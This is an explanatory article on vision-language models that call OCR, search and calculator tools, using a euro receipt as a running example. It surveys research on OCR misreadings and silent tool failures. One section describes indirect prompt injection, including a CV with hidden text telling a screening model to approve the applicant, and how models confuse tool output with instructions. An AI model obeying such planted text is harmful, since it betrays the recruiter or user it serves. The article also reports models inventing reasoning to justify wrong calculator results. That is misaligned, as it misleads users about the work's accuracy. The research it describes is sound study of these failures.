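# Vision-language models that call OCR, search and calculation tools, and the safety problems this creates

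## How a vision-language model calls a tool

A vision-language model is a machine learning model that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe photographs, answer questions about charts and pull figures out of scanned documents. Many can also call a tool, which means having an outside program do part of the task. One common tool is optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the text in an image into machine-readable characters. Others search the web or do arithmetic. The program's result, called the tool output, goes back to the model, which uses it to continue. Tools extend what a model can do, but the answer then depends on programs that sometimes fail and on documents and web pages that anyone can write.

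### Why a model needs tools

*Empowering Multimodal LLMs with External Tools* (An, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical design of a vision-language model. An encoder turns the image into numerical features, a projector maps those features into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model processes them alongside the user's text. The language model then writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it.

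The image encoder can lose small print. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* that encoding an image once, at the start, creates a bottleneck because all later reasoning must use the same fixed features. A faded digit on a photographed receipt covers few pixels, and if the encoder blurs it, the language model has no clearer version to use. An OCR program, or a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image, gives the model a second reading.

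Even a highly capable model needs a tool to get facts newer than its training, such as today's exchange rate. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for software developers, gives current prices and today's weather as examples.

It is less clear that models need a tool for arithmetic. *Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Davis, Sadiq and colleagues, 2025) listed precise calculation and counting objects among the weaknesses of vision-language models, and *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) still described language models as often unreliable at adding numbers. The best current models, however, add up a short receipt without trouble. A calculator is still worth calling. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) pointed out that a computer can divide without any machine learning and that a separate step leaves a value someone can check.

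### The tool-call loop

Hallinan and colleagues represent a tool as a set of four parts, *t* = {*n*, *d*, *p*, *e*}, where *n* is the tool's name, *d* the documentation that explains what it does, *p* the parameters (the arguments it accepts) and *e* the executable program. The model reads the name, documentation and parameters, but never the program, so a poor description can mislead it. In one of their examples, two tools answer medical questions, one using web forums and the other using medical journals, and at first the model cannot tell from the descriptions which is which.

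The developer's software sends these descriptions along with the user's message. Both become part of the context, which is everything the model reads before its next step, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any images and any earlier tool outputs. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, another guide for developers, the descriptions go into the system prompt in a syntax that the model learned during training. They take up space in the context. OpenAI advises offering fewer than about 20 tools at the start of a turn because a short list improves accuracy.

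The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one tool with given arguments. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model responds to a question about the weather with a short block of JSON, a standard format for structured data. The block contains an identifier, the tool name get_weather, and arguments for the city (San Francisco) and the temperature unit. The model generates this block token by token, like the rest of its output. Anthropic notes that the model "never runs anything on its own", so the block has no effect until other software acts on it.

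The harness is the software that takes the tool's name and arguments from the model's request, runs the program and collects the result. It often runs on the developer's own machines. But Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, where the model may search several times before the developer's application receives anything.

The harness returns the tool output as a new message that includes the call's identifier. The output can be text, an image or a document. If the program crashed or a service was down, the harness can mark the message as an error, and the model may try again or report the problem to the user. The harness does not mark the message as an error if the program runs normally but returns a wrong number.

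The model then receives the whole conversation again with the tool output added. It may call another tool, which repeats the loop, or write its final answer. The loop also stops if the model reaches a length limit or refuses to continue. A model and its harness make up an agent when they work in this loop, with each tool output informing the next step.

Hallinan and colleagues express the cycle as probabilities. The model *M* first draws its text *s* from *P*<sub>M</sub>(*s* | *q*, *T*), where *q* is the user's query and *T* is the set of tools. The model reads only the tools' descriptions. After the harness runs the call *c* and gets the result *r*, the model draws its next text *s*′ from *P*<sub>M</sub>(*s*′ | *q*, *T*, *c*, *r*). This text depends on everything to the right of the bar, including both the user's query *q* and the tool output *r*.

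### A receipt in euros

Suppose a traveller photographs a receipt and asks an agent for the total in US dollars. The receipt lists three items, at 12.80, 7.50 and 9.90 euros. The agent has an OCR tool, a calculator and a web search tool, and it makes four calls when everything works.

| Tool | What the model sends | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| OCR | The photograph | 12.80, 7.50, 9.90 |
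| Calculator | 12.80 + 7.50 + 9.90 | 30.20 |
| Search | A query for the euro–dollar rate | 1.10 dollars per euro |
| Calculator | 30.20 × 1.10 | 33.22 |

The model replies that the receipt comes to 33.22 dollars.

The model chose the tools, copied figures from one tool's output into the next tool's arguments, and stopped once it had what the traveller wanted. The calculator did all the arithmetic. The search could have come first, since it uses nothing from the receipt, but the multiplication requires both the total and the rate. The calculator receives only the numbers the model sends, not the photograph, so it would not correct a misread figure.

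### Three routes from a picture to the model

The example used OCR, but the model can also read text directly from the image through its encoder. This gives it the layout as well as the words, which helps it match a price to the item printed beside it. It can still misread small or faded characters, and it produces no transcript to check unless someone asks for one.

With an OCR tool, a separate program reads the text in an image and passes it to the model as a string of characters. Davis and colleagues group OCR with automatic captioning as ways of turning an image into text before a model works on it, and warn that the conversion can lose information. For example, a plain list of numbers doesn't show which one was on the line marked "total".

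The remaining route is to copy text directly from the file instead of reading it from an image. Many PDFs and office documents store their words as characters in a text layer, which software can copy exactly without OCR. But the text layer may not match what a reader sees on the page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV. A recruiter would miss the hidden text, but a model that screens applications from the extracted text would read it.

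A photograph of a paper receipt has no text layer, so the model has to read the pixels itself or call an OCR tool. A PDF receipt from a shop usually has a text layer. Some harnesses give the model both the page image and the extracted text, which may not match.

### From text-only models to trained tool use

Early systems had to use tools to process images, because their language models could not take images as input. In March 2023, *Visual ChatGPT* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) connected the text-only ChatGPT to 22 vision models. ChatGPT received each image only as a file name. Its prompt gave each vision model's name, use, and input and output formats, along with an instruction to stay faithful to the tools' outputs and not invent image content.

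*MM-REACT* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, used a loop similar to those in present-day agents. ChatGPT wrote a thought and an action request. The software detected the request by a fixed keyword, ran the matching program and returned the result as text labelled "observation". The tools included OCR, Bing search and a mathematics tool, and in one demonstration the system added up travel costs from several receipts. The evidence consists of worked examples. Yang and colleagues found accuracy hard to measure without labelled test sets, and they acknowledged that the vision tools could make mistakes.

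ViperGPT, also from March 2023, instead had its language model, Codex, write a complete Python program for each question before any tool ran. To work out how many muffins each child in a picture should get, the program found the muffins and the children, then divided the number of muffins by the number of children. With eight muffins and two children, it returned four. On GQA, a test of multi-step visual reasoning, Surís and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy for ViperGPT, a modest gain over the 44.7% that BLIP-2 reached by answering directly. BLIP-2 is a vision-language model that ViperGPT also used as one of its tools.

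A ViperGPT program could branch and repeat steps, but only in ways Codex had written into it beforehand. An odd result could change the answer but not add a new step. In a loop like MM-REACT's, the model reads each observation before choosing its next step. This lets it recover from a failed search or call another tool if needed, but it also matters for safety because any tool output can redirect the work.

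By 2025 developers were training models to use tools on images while reasoning. Su and colleagues survey this work, which ranges from prompting alone to supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). Such a model can crop and enlarge part of an image, examine it and then look elsewhere, or write its own code to process the image. Training also makes tool calls more reliable. Anthropic reports that its model Claude calls certain standard tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, because its training included thousands of successful runs with those exact tool descriptions. These newer models also take in the image directly, so they can compare it with OCR output, which ChatGPT could not do in 2023.

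### Why a tool output can act as an instruction

In the receipt example, the traveller's question sets the task and the tool outputs supply facts, but both have the same form inside the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a language model's input as one continuous stream of tokens, which tags divide into roles such as user, assistant and tool. In Harmony, the message format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, special tokens mark where a message begins and what role it has. If instructions conflict, Harmony gives priority to system messages, then to developer, user and assistant messages, and last to tool outputs (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's interface places a tool output inside a message whose role is "user", and only the block's type identifies it as a tool output.

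When a model follows such a ranking of roles, it does so because it was trained to. No separate mechanism stops it from following a sentence in a tool output as a command.

Engineers have fixed the same problem in other technologies. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how the old telephone network carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle at the right pitch could operate the switches. A new system in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar flaw, which programmers can now avoid by sending queries in a form that makes the database treat a customer's entry strictly as data. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model does nothing with its input except predict the next token. He expects that training a model to favour genuine instructions,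 or marking outside text as data, will reduce the risk but not remove it.

Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to a piece of text. The text's wording influenced the role more than its label did. Text written like a user's request registered mostly as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output.

An indirect prompt injection attack exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content that the model will read while doing someone else's task. In David C's example, the hidden text is an instruction to the screening model to approve the applicant, who needs no access to the recruiter's system. Receipts, charts and web pages can also contain such text, which can reach the model by any of the routes described above.

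How an agent should treat such text depends on a trust boundary, the line between sources whose instructions it should follow and sources it should treat only as information. OpenAI draws one in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names the company itself, developers and users as sources of instructions. The April 2025 edition of the spec (OpenAI, 2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The first edition, from 2024, treats any instructions found in images, file attachments or tool outputs as information by default, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The default still allows a user to photograph a form and ask the model to fill it in as the form directs.

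In the traveller example, the traveller and the developer are on the trusted side of the boundary, while the photograph, the OCR text, the calculator's result and the exchange-rate page are on the untrusted side. The model still has to use the untrusted content, since it needs the rate of 1.10 to convert the total. If the rate on the page were false, the model could respect the trust boundary and still report the wrong number of dollars.

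## What an OCR error does to the answer

A misread price can make the receipt total as wrong as a false exchange rate can, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose a slightly blurred photograph makes the OCR tool read 12.80 as 72.80. The calculator adds 72.80, 7.50 and 9.90 and returns 90.20, the correct sum of the numbers it received. The search finds the right rate of 1.10 dollars per euro, the calculator multiplies the sum by it, and the model tells the traveller that the receipt comes to 99.22 dollars instead of 33.22.

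### Why nothing looks wrong

The OCR program ran normally, so the misreading is a silent error, a wrong tool output with no error message. The final answer looks correct because 72.80 euros is a believable price and every later step worked properly.

The later steps do not shrink the error either. If the prices are *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> and the exchange rate is *r*, the answer is *r*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>), so an error of *e* in any one price changes the answer by *re*. Here *e* is 60 euros and *r* is 1.10, so the answer is 66 dollars too high. If the tool had misread the last digit instead and returned 12.88, the answer would have been only 9 cents too high. The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate, the number of edits needed to correct a transcript divided by the length of the correct text. Both mistakes raise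 it by the same amount because each is one wrong digit.

An agent could still catch the mistake. Many receipts include a total, and a printed total of 30.20 would not match 90.20. The model may also have the photograph in its context and could reread the price. But nothing in the tool output gives it a reason to check.

### How OCR engines and vision-language models misread

A traditional OCR engine, such as the open-source Tesseract, identifies characters by their shape and uses little or no information about which sentences are likely. A vision-language model also uses the text it has already written to predict what comes next, and this prediction can override what is on the page. Some OCR tools are themselves small vision-language models trained to transcribe documents, so calling an OCR tool does not always add a different method of reading the page.

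*DianJin-OCR-R1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a traditional OCR system and a vision-language model both misread a Chinese seal with the name of a villagers' group. The traditional system, PP-StructureV3, got three of the 19 characters wrong. The vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote a fluent and believable name for a different organisation, a rural credit cooperative's local branch, which the seal did not mention.

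The first kind of error is the more familiar one. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, lists the typical mistakes of traditional systems as substituted, inserted or deleted characters and wrongly divided text. Such mistakes often produce a visible misspelling in ordinary prose, but in a column of prices they produce a different price. In a table, a program can also read every figure correctly and still put one in the wrong row.

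*OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) traces the passages that generative models invent or omit to lost visual detail, partial coverage of complex layouts, and mistakes that build up over a long transcript. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional engines on scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic books. Overall accuracy did not separate the two groups. On the Greek pages, the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B and the traditional engine Kraken both had a median character error rate of 4.1%. But only the vision-language models got stuck repeating text, added stray formatting codes or put Latin letters into Arabic lines. A traditional engine's output is more constrained in length and alphabet.

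Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested how often OCR systems replace the text on a page with more likely wording. They altered about 5% of the characters in web texts, turning "standard" into "sdanartd", for example, and rendered the results as sharp page images for 15 systems to transcribe. They then measured what share of each system's errors on scrambled English words restored the original word. The share was zero for both traditional engines, Tesseract and docTR, and 58.63% for olmOCR, a vision-language model specialised in OCR. It was also zero for Gemini-3-Flash, so not every vision-language model does this. Errors also increased on unaltered words. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on those words was 2.93% on the scrambled pages, against 0.40% on clean ones.

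The rest of the picture can also affect how a model reads a word. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 images in which a misspelt word appears in a scene that suggests the normal spelling, such as "ieopard" for "leopard". The 15 models they tested replaced the printed word with the expected one in 8.45% to 58.51% of cases. When the researchers covered everything except the word in grey, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 29.58% to 11.01%, although the word was unchanged. They designed the images to provoke this mistake, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday accuracy.

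Neither experiment used prices, which have no expected spelling for a model to restore. The closest evidence is a smaller test in which Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read one highlighted word per page. The model restored 4.9% of scrambled words. It restored none of the words whose letters the researchers had replaced at random, but it misread 17.2% of them by a character or two. A price is probably more like a random string than a misspelt word, so a model reading the receipt directly seems more likely to misread a digit than to invent a new price.

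### From misread text to wrong answers

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much OCR errors affect later answers in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's context. An OCR system usually has to convert scanned documents to text first. The paper's benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,561 page images from seven fields, including law, finance and textbooks. Annotators corrected a transcript of every page. GPT-4o wrote questions from the corrected transcripts, and 8,498 remained after language models and people filtered them.

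Zhang and colleagues then compared answers based on correct transcripts with answers based on OCR output, using the same retrieval programs and answering models for both. They scored answers by F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. The average score was 36.1 out of 100 with correct text and 31.1 with text from the best OCR system, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a loss of about 14%. Scores were low even with correct text, partly because retrieval often missed the right passage. The answering models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B) were also small and are now well out of date, so the drop is more informative than the scores themselves. The drop was much larger for some material. On questions about charts, the score fell from 32.9 to 9.3 with MinerU, an OCR system that could not read charts.

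The researchers also added two kinds of errors in controlled amounts. They distorted the page images and ran three OCR systems on them to produce recognition mistakes that change the meaning, such as 72.80, which they call semantic noise. They also used rules to add formatting noise to the correct transcripts, such as extra spaces, bold markers or a table written in a different markup language, which leaves the meaning unchanged.

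Severe semantic noise, which damaged the evidence for more than 60% of the questions, cut the performance of most retrieval programs and answering models by nearly half. Formatting noise hardly affected questions about plain text. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it reduced retrieval performance by up to 12.7%, and it affected larger answering models less. This difference makes sense because a capable model can ignore a stray bold marker but cannot work out the right price from a wrong one unless something else on the page reveals it.

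*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a much stronger answering model, GPT-5, and harder documents. Its benchmark, InduOCRBench, has 570 documents from business and other sources, including watermarked pages, handwriting and tables that continue across pages. GPT-5 answered 89.76% of questions correctly from perfect transcripts and 73.54% from OCR text. The stronger model raised the scores, but OCR errors still lowered its accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

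In one example, a contract sets a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of 2,000 dollars a day, with earlier figures of 90 days and 5,000 dollars struck through. The OCR system transcribed every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, which produced "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The answering model could not determine which terms applied and attributed the ambiguity to the contract's drafting. Across documents whose formatting carries meaning, OCR accuracy averaged 82.9%, but only 52.8% of the answers were right.

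Watermarked pages showed the opposite pattern, with 80.5% OCR accuracy and 90.2% of answers right, because the model could use the surrounding text to make up for damaged words. Very long images had the lowest scores, with 23.6% OCR accuracy and 42.6% of answers right. Sun and colleagues include shopping receipts and phone screenshots in this group. The traveller's receipt has only three items, so it should be easier to read. But the surrounding text gives the model little help with a misread price, because prices do not predict one another as neighbouring words do.

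### Comparing two readings

A second reading can expose a mistake in the first. In DianJin-OCR-R1, a system built by Chen and colleagues, a vision-language model first writes its own transcript of an image. It then receives transcripts from two other OCR programs, compares all three, looks at the image again and writes a final version. If the model read 12.80 on the receipt and the OCR tool returned 72.80, the disagreement would lead the model to check that price again.

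To look again, the model returns to the image already in its context as it writes the comparison, without receiving a new or enlarged picture. Chen and colleagues checked this by measuring attention, the weight the model gives to each part of its context. In the better of their two trained versions, attention to the image spiked in 91% of the seal tests. The spikes indicate that the model used the image again, but not that it drew the right conclusion.

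Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 examples each of seals, tables and formulas. The better version used reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate final transcripts. They tested it on 432 seals and counted a transcript as correct only if the whole name was right.

| System | Seals read correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-OCR alone | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with both OCR results, no extra training | 56.0% |
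| PP-StructureV3 alone | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with training but no OCR results | 63.4% |
| DianJin-OCR-R1, with training and both OCR results | 76.6% |

The model scored 13.2 percentage points higher when trained with the OCR results than when trained without them. Given the OCR results but no training, it scored 56.0%, lower than if it had copied PP-StructureV3 every time. This model seems to have had to learn which reading to trust.

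The gain on tables was tiny, from 0.897 to 0.901 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. With training alone, the model already read tables better than both OCR programs it called, which scored 0.818 and 0.845, so their output could help it only a little.

Comparing readings can reveal an error only when the readings differ. For the seal examples, Chen and colleagues instructed the model to return to the image when the results differed. If the model and both OCR programs had read 72.80, that instruction would not have applied. They do not report how often all three made the same mistake.

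Cheng and colleagues counted how often models agreed on a wrong reading of their misspelt words. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash returned identical text for 474 of the 781 images, and 18 of those shared readings were wrong. In 16 of the 18, all three models wrote the expected word instead of the printed one. Individually, the models misread about 33%, 15% and 12% of the images. If their errors were independent, all three would misread the same image only about four times, and not always as the same word. Adding a fourth model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, removed none of the 18 errors and caused 165 correct readings to be rejected.

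Unclear print can also mislead several models in the same way. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a transcription system that accepts a reading when two models agree and asks a person when they differ. In one historical document, a line break splits the surname Taibout after "Tai-". Claude and Qwen both mistook the hyphen for a faded letter and wrote "Taitbout", so the system accepted the wrong name without asking anyone.

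Most archives have no correct transcripts, so agreement between OCR engines is often the only thing anyone can measure. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared the engines Textract and Tesseract on 400,000 pages. It could measure how much their texts differed, but not how often either engine was wrong.

Pairing a vision-language model with a traditional engine should help with rewritten words, since the traditional engines that Lee and colleagues tested never restored one. It would help less with a blurred 1 that looks like a 7. More reasoning by the same model is not a dependable substitute for a second OCR system. Cheng and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL replaced 19.46% of the misspelt words in its ordinary form and 37.90% in its reasoning form. In one case the reasoning form identified the printed letters "uher" but treated them as a possible error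 and answered "usher". At the largest size the two forms performed about equally. For the receipt, checking the printed total would be better than rereading the same blurred digit, because the total is separate evidence.

### Whether newer models still need an OCR tool

If the receipt is cleanly printed, the model may read it well enough by itself, and the OCR call then only adds another possible source of error. On the unaltered English pages that Lee and colleagues used, Gemini-3-Flash and the small model Qwen3.5-4B each got 0.35% of words wrong, and Tesseract got 0.40% wrong. Each rate amounts to about two mistakes on a 600-word page. *OCRBench v2* (2025) had already reported that adding an OCR program's output to a vision-language model's prompt did not help much across its range of tasks.

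OCR systems have more room to improve on harder documents. Sun and colleagues tested them on OmniDocBench, a widely used document benchmark, and on their own collection. The scores below are out of 100 and average the results for text, formulas and tables.

| System | Type | OmniDocBench | InduOCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | OCR-specialised vision-language model | 92.9 | 78.2 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | General vision-language model | 88.0 | 74.5 |
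| MinerU2.5 | OCR-specialised vision-language model | 90.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General vision-language model | 89.2 | 70.9 |
| Hunyuan-OCR | OCR-specialised vision-language model | 94.1 | 68.1 |
| PP-StructureV3 | Traditional pipeline | 86.7 | 60.3 |

Hunyuan-OCR had the best score on the standard benchmark but fell behind four other systems on the harder one. Its table score dropped from 91.8 to 52.5, while its text score dropped only from 95.8 to 86.1. The general models did well against specialised ones and beat the traditional pipeline on both benchmarks, which supports the objection. These systems all date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher.

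Sun and colleagues also had GPT-5 answer questions from images of the retrieved pages instead of OCR text, and its accuracy fell from 73.54% to 52.92%. The main exception was documents with meaningful formatting, where images raised accuracy from 40.32% to 51.58% because GPT-5 could see details such as crossed-out words. The overall result is evidence against removing OCR from such systems, though it covers one 2025 model and a simple set-up that passed the page images straight to it.

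A model may benefit more from a tool that crops and enlarges images than from OCR. When Cheng and colleagues cropped their images to the target word and enlarged the small crops, GPT-5.2's share of correct readings rose from 67.35% to 89.88% without a second program reading the text. Poor photographs remain a problem for newer models too. With moderate blur, the share of words that GPT-5.5 replaced rose from 19.46% to 40.20%.

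A current model could reasonably skip the OCR call for a sharp photograph of a short receipt. It could still misread 12.80 as 72.80, so it should list the prices in its reply for the traveller to check against the receipt.

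## The broken calculator and other silent failures

In the receipt example, the calculator worked correctly but received a wrong price. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested the reverse by giving language models a calculator that returned wrong results for correctly entered problems. The calculator gave no error message, so a model could notice a mistake only by comparing the result with its own estimate.

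### The 2024 calculator experiment

Sun and colleagues sort tool errors by where they start. The model may send a wrong input, such as a misread price. The context may lack something the tool needs, as when a robot's planner has no record of what is inside a closed cupboard. Or the tool itself may be wrong, as when an object detector labels a tomato as an apple. Unlike a badly formed input, a mistake inside the tool usually doesn't trigger an error message.

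A tool's error needs attention only when it is large enough to harm the task. If *o* is the tool's output and *o*\* the correct output, this means *d*(*o*, *o*\*) > *ε*, where *d*(*o*, *o*\*) is the distance between them and *ε* is the largest distance that does no harm. A traveller might accept an error of 9 cents in the receipt total but not one of 66 dollars.

The researchers generated 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The hardest problems used numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Each prompt showed a problem and a calculator result that the researchers had corrupted in one of three ways. If the right answer was 25, they might change a digit (21), add or remove digits (205) or flip the sign (−25).

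| Model | Best score without a calculator | Score with correct results | Score with wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than they could do without one. They often copied the wrong result and invented steps to justify it. This is over-trust, which means accepting a tool's output when the model already has better evidence against it. The table somewhat overstates the drop in scores, because the first column gives each model's best score across three prompts. GPT-4 got only 64.0% right when it had to answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning.

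People also over-trust calculators. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) showed that college students uncritically used an onscreen calculator that sometimes gave wrong answers. In one study, the calculator produced its wrong answers by adding 15%.

A short warning helped most of the models. Sun and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model that the tool could be wrong and asking it to verify the output. GPT-3.5's score rose from 23% to 53% and Command-R+'s from 57% to 76%, but Command-R's did not improve.

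The researchers then gave the models an easier task. They mixed 300 correct results in with the wrong ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each result, so guessing would score 50%. Without a warning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged 92% of the results correctly, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. The warning raised GPT-4's score to 95% and GPT-3.5's to 86%, but also made the smaller models more likely to reject correct results. The larger models could spot most of the wrong results even on problems they had failed to solve themselves.

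### Checking 47 × 23

A model can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. One version of Sun and colleagues' prompt included a checklist covering the sign, the size, the last digit and then all the digits. The table applies the first three checks to four wrong results a calculator might return for 47 × 23, which is 1,081.

| Result | Sign | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,081 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
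| 10,810 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1,801 | Passes | Fails only a close check | Passes |
| 1,091 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The model can reject −1,081 just by checking signs, because both numbers in its call are positive, so their product must also be positive.

If the calculator returns 10,810 for 47 × 23, the model can round the numbers to 50 and 20 and expect something near 1,000. It can also check the last digit, which must be 1 because 7 × 3 is 21.

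The result 1,801 for 47 × 23 has two digits swapped; the correct answer is 1,081. It has the right last digit and the right number of digits, so a rough estimate of 1,000 may not be enough to rule it out. An upper limit is a better check. Since 47 is less than 50 and 23 is less than 25, the answer must be less than 1,250.

The last result, 1,091, is wrong only in the tens digit and passes all three checks. To catch the error, the model would have to do the multiplication itself, for example by adding 47 × 20 = 940 and 47 × 3 = 141.

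In the experiment, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 caught flipped signs most often, GPT-3.5 and Command-R caught errors of magnitude, and Command-R+ caught wrong last digits. Whether a model rejected a result depended more on how many characters were wrong than on how far off the number was. All five did much worse when the right answer was over a million.

These models are now out of date, and a current one can multiply 47 by 23 without help. But many tools return information that a model cannot work out for itself, such as an exchange rate.

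### A robot with faulty vision

Sun and colleagues also tested errors that tools made on their own. They used ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot does household tasks. An object detector listed what was in view, and an action planner chose the robot's next move. If the detector called a tomato an apple, the planner received the false label without warning.

The researchers showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the robot's view, its task and the output of one tool, and asked whether to accept the output. They collected 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs. They scored the models by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false positives and here has a maximum of 100.

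GPT-4o scored 43 and Gemini 49 on the planner with a plain prompt. Step-by-step reasoning and a list of common failures raised these scores to 60 and 65. Their best scores on the detector were 69 and 67, and no prompt improved GPT-4o by more than a point. Both models could tell that something was wrong with the detector's output but not whether the error exceeded *ε*, and they often rejected outputs whose mistakes had nothing to do with the task.

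### Loud and quiet failures

Each model in *Tools Fail* had a single output to judge and, at least in the accept-or-reject tests, was explicitly asked to judge it. An agent carrying out a longer task has to detect a bad output while working on something else. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which involve simulated services such as a file system, share trading and travel booking. The agents worked only with text.

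In each trial with a fault, the test software made one tool call go wrong and let later calls work normally. Three loud failures came with an error message: a tool timed out, disappeared or rejected an argument as if someone had renamed it. In the quiet failure, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Other trials had no fault, to show how often agents report problems anyway.

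Kraishan measured detection separately from recovery. For detection, a language model read the tool call, its result and what the agent said next, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without information about which trials had faults. Its judgements matched Kraishan's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both labelled. For recovery, the software checked whether the simulated services ended up in the same state as when the agent's model did the task without a fault.

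| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Services ended in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents noticed 91.3% of the loud failures and 58.8% of the quiet ones. The figure for quiet failures overstates how well agents detected them, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials where the call had succeeded, only 32 percentage points less often.

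Because agents behave differently from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

A wrong value therefore looks almost harmless, but this measure covers only what the agent did to the services, not what it told the user. The traveller's agent changes nothing in any service, so it would count as fully recovered even after reporting 99.22 dollars instead of 33.22.

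Kraishan also compared three pairs of models, from Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before acting, and an ordinary instruction-following model from the same family. The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same.

This evidence is limited because the gap in detection was clear only for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it also counted as having missed it. If reasoning models do more of their checking silently, that could explain why they changed course more often while reporting fewer problems. Still, the results are no reason to expect a reasoning model to be safer when tools fail.

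### What has changed since 2024

Models have become much better at arithmetic, but they still accept wrong results from tools. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents small data tables to analyse and altered their tools' outputs, but left the tables correct. Some of the changes were the same kind as in 2024, such as flipped signs and totals multiplied by some factor. On 34 numerical tasks with the same agent software, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 100% to 32%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 100% to 68%. Most of the tables had only about five or six rows, so the agents could easily have checked the results against them.

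In one example, an agent asks which shop had the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount, $450,000, with the wrong shop's name. The amount's sign, size and last digit are all correct, so the agent can only find the mistake by checking the table again. The same would apply to a receipt if a tool returned a correct price with the wrong item.

Calling the tool again often helped when the fault happened only once. When the fault could recur, some agents checked, got more wrong results and still answered incorrectly.

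Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Fail* that agents often don't make that second call. In one condition, a tool returned a wrong result the first time and worked properly afterwards. They designed the wrong results to be obvious, such as a negative price or the weather for Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. The percentages below are the share of tasks each model completed.

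| Model and prompt | Error message on first call | Silent error on first call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 49.00% | 5.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompt warning of failures | 75.50% | 27.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard prompt | 59.75% | 6.75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt warning of failures | 65.25% | 43.25% |

With no faults and the standard prompt, the two models completed 77.00% and 71.25% of the tasks. These results look far worse than the 60.4% recovery in Kraishan's test, but Zhu and colleagues deliberately corrupted values that later steps needed.

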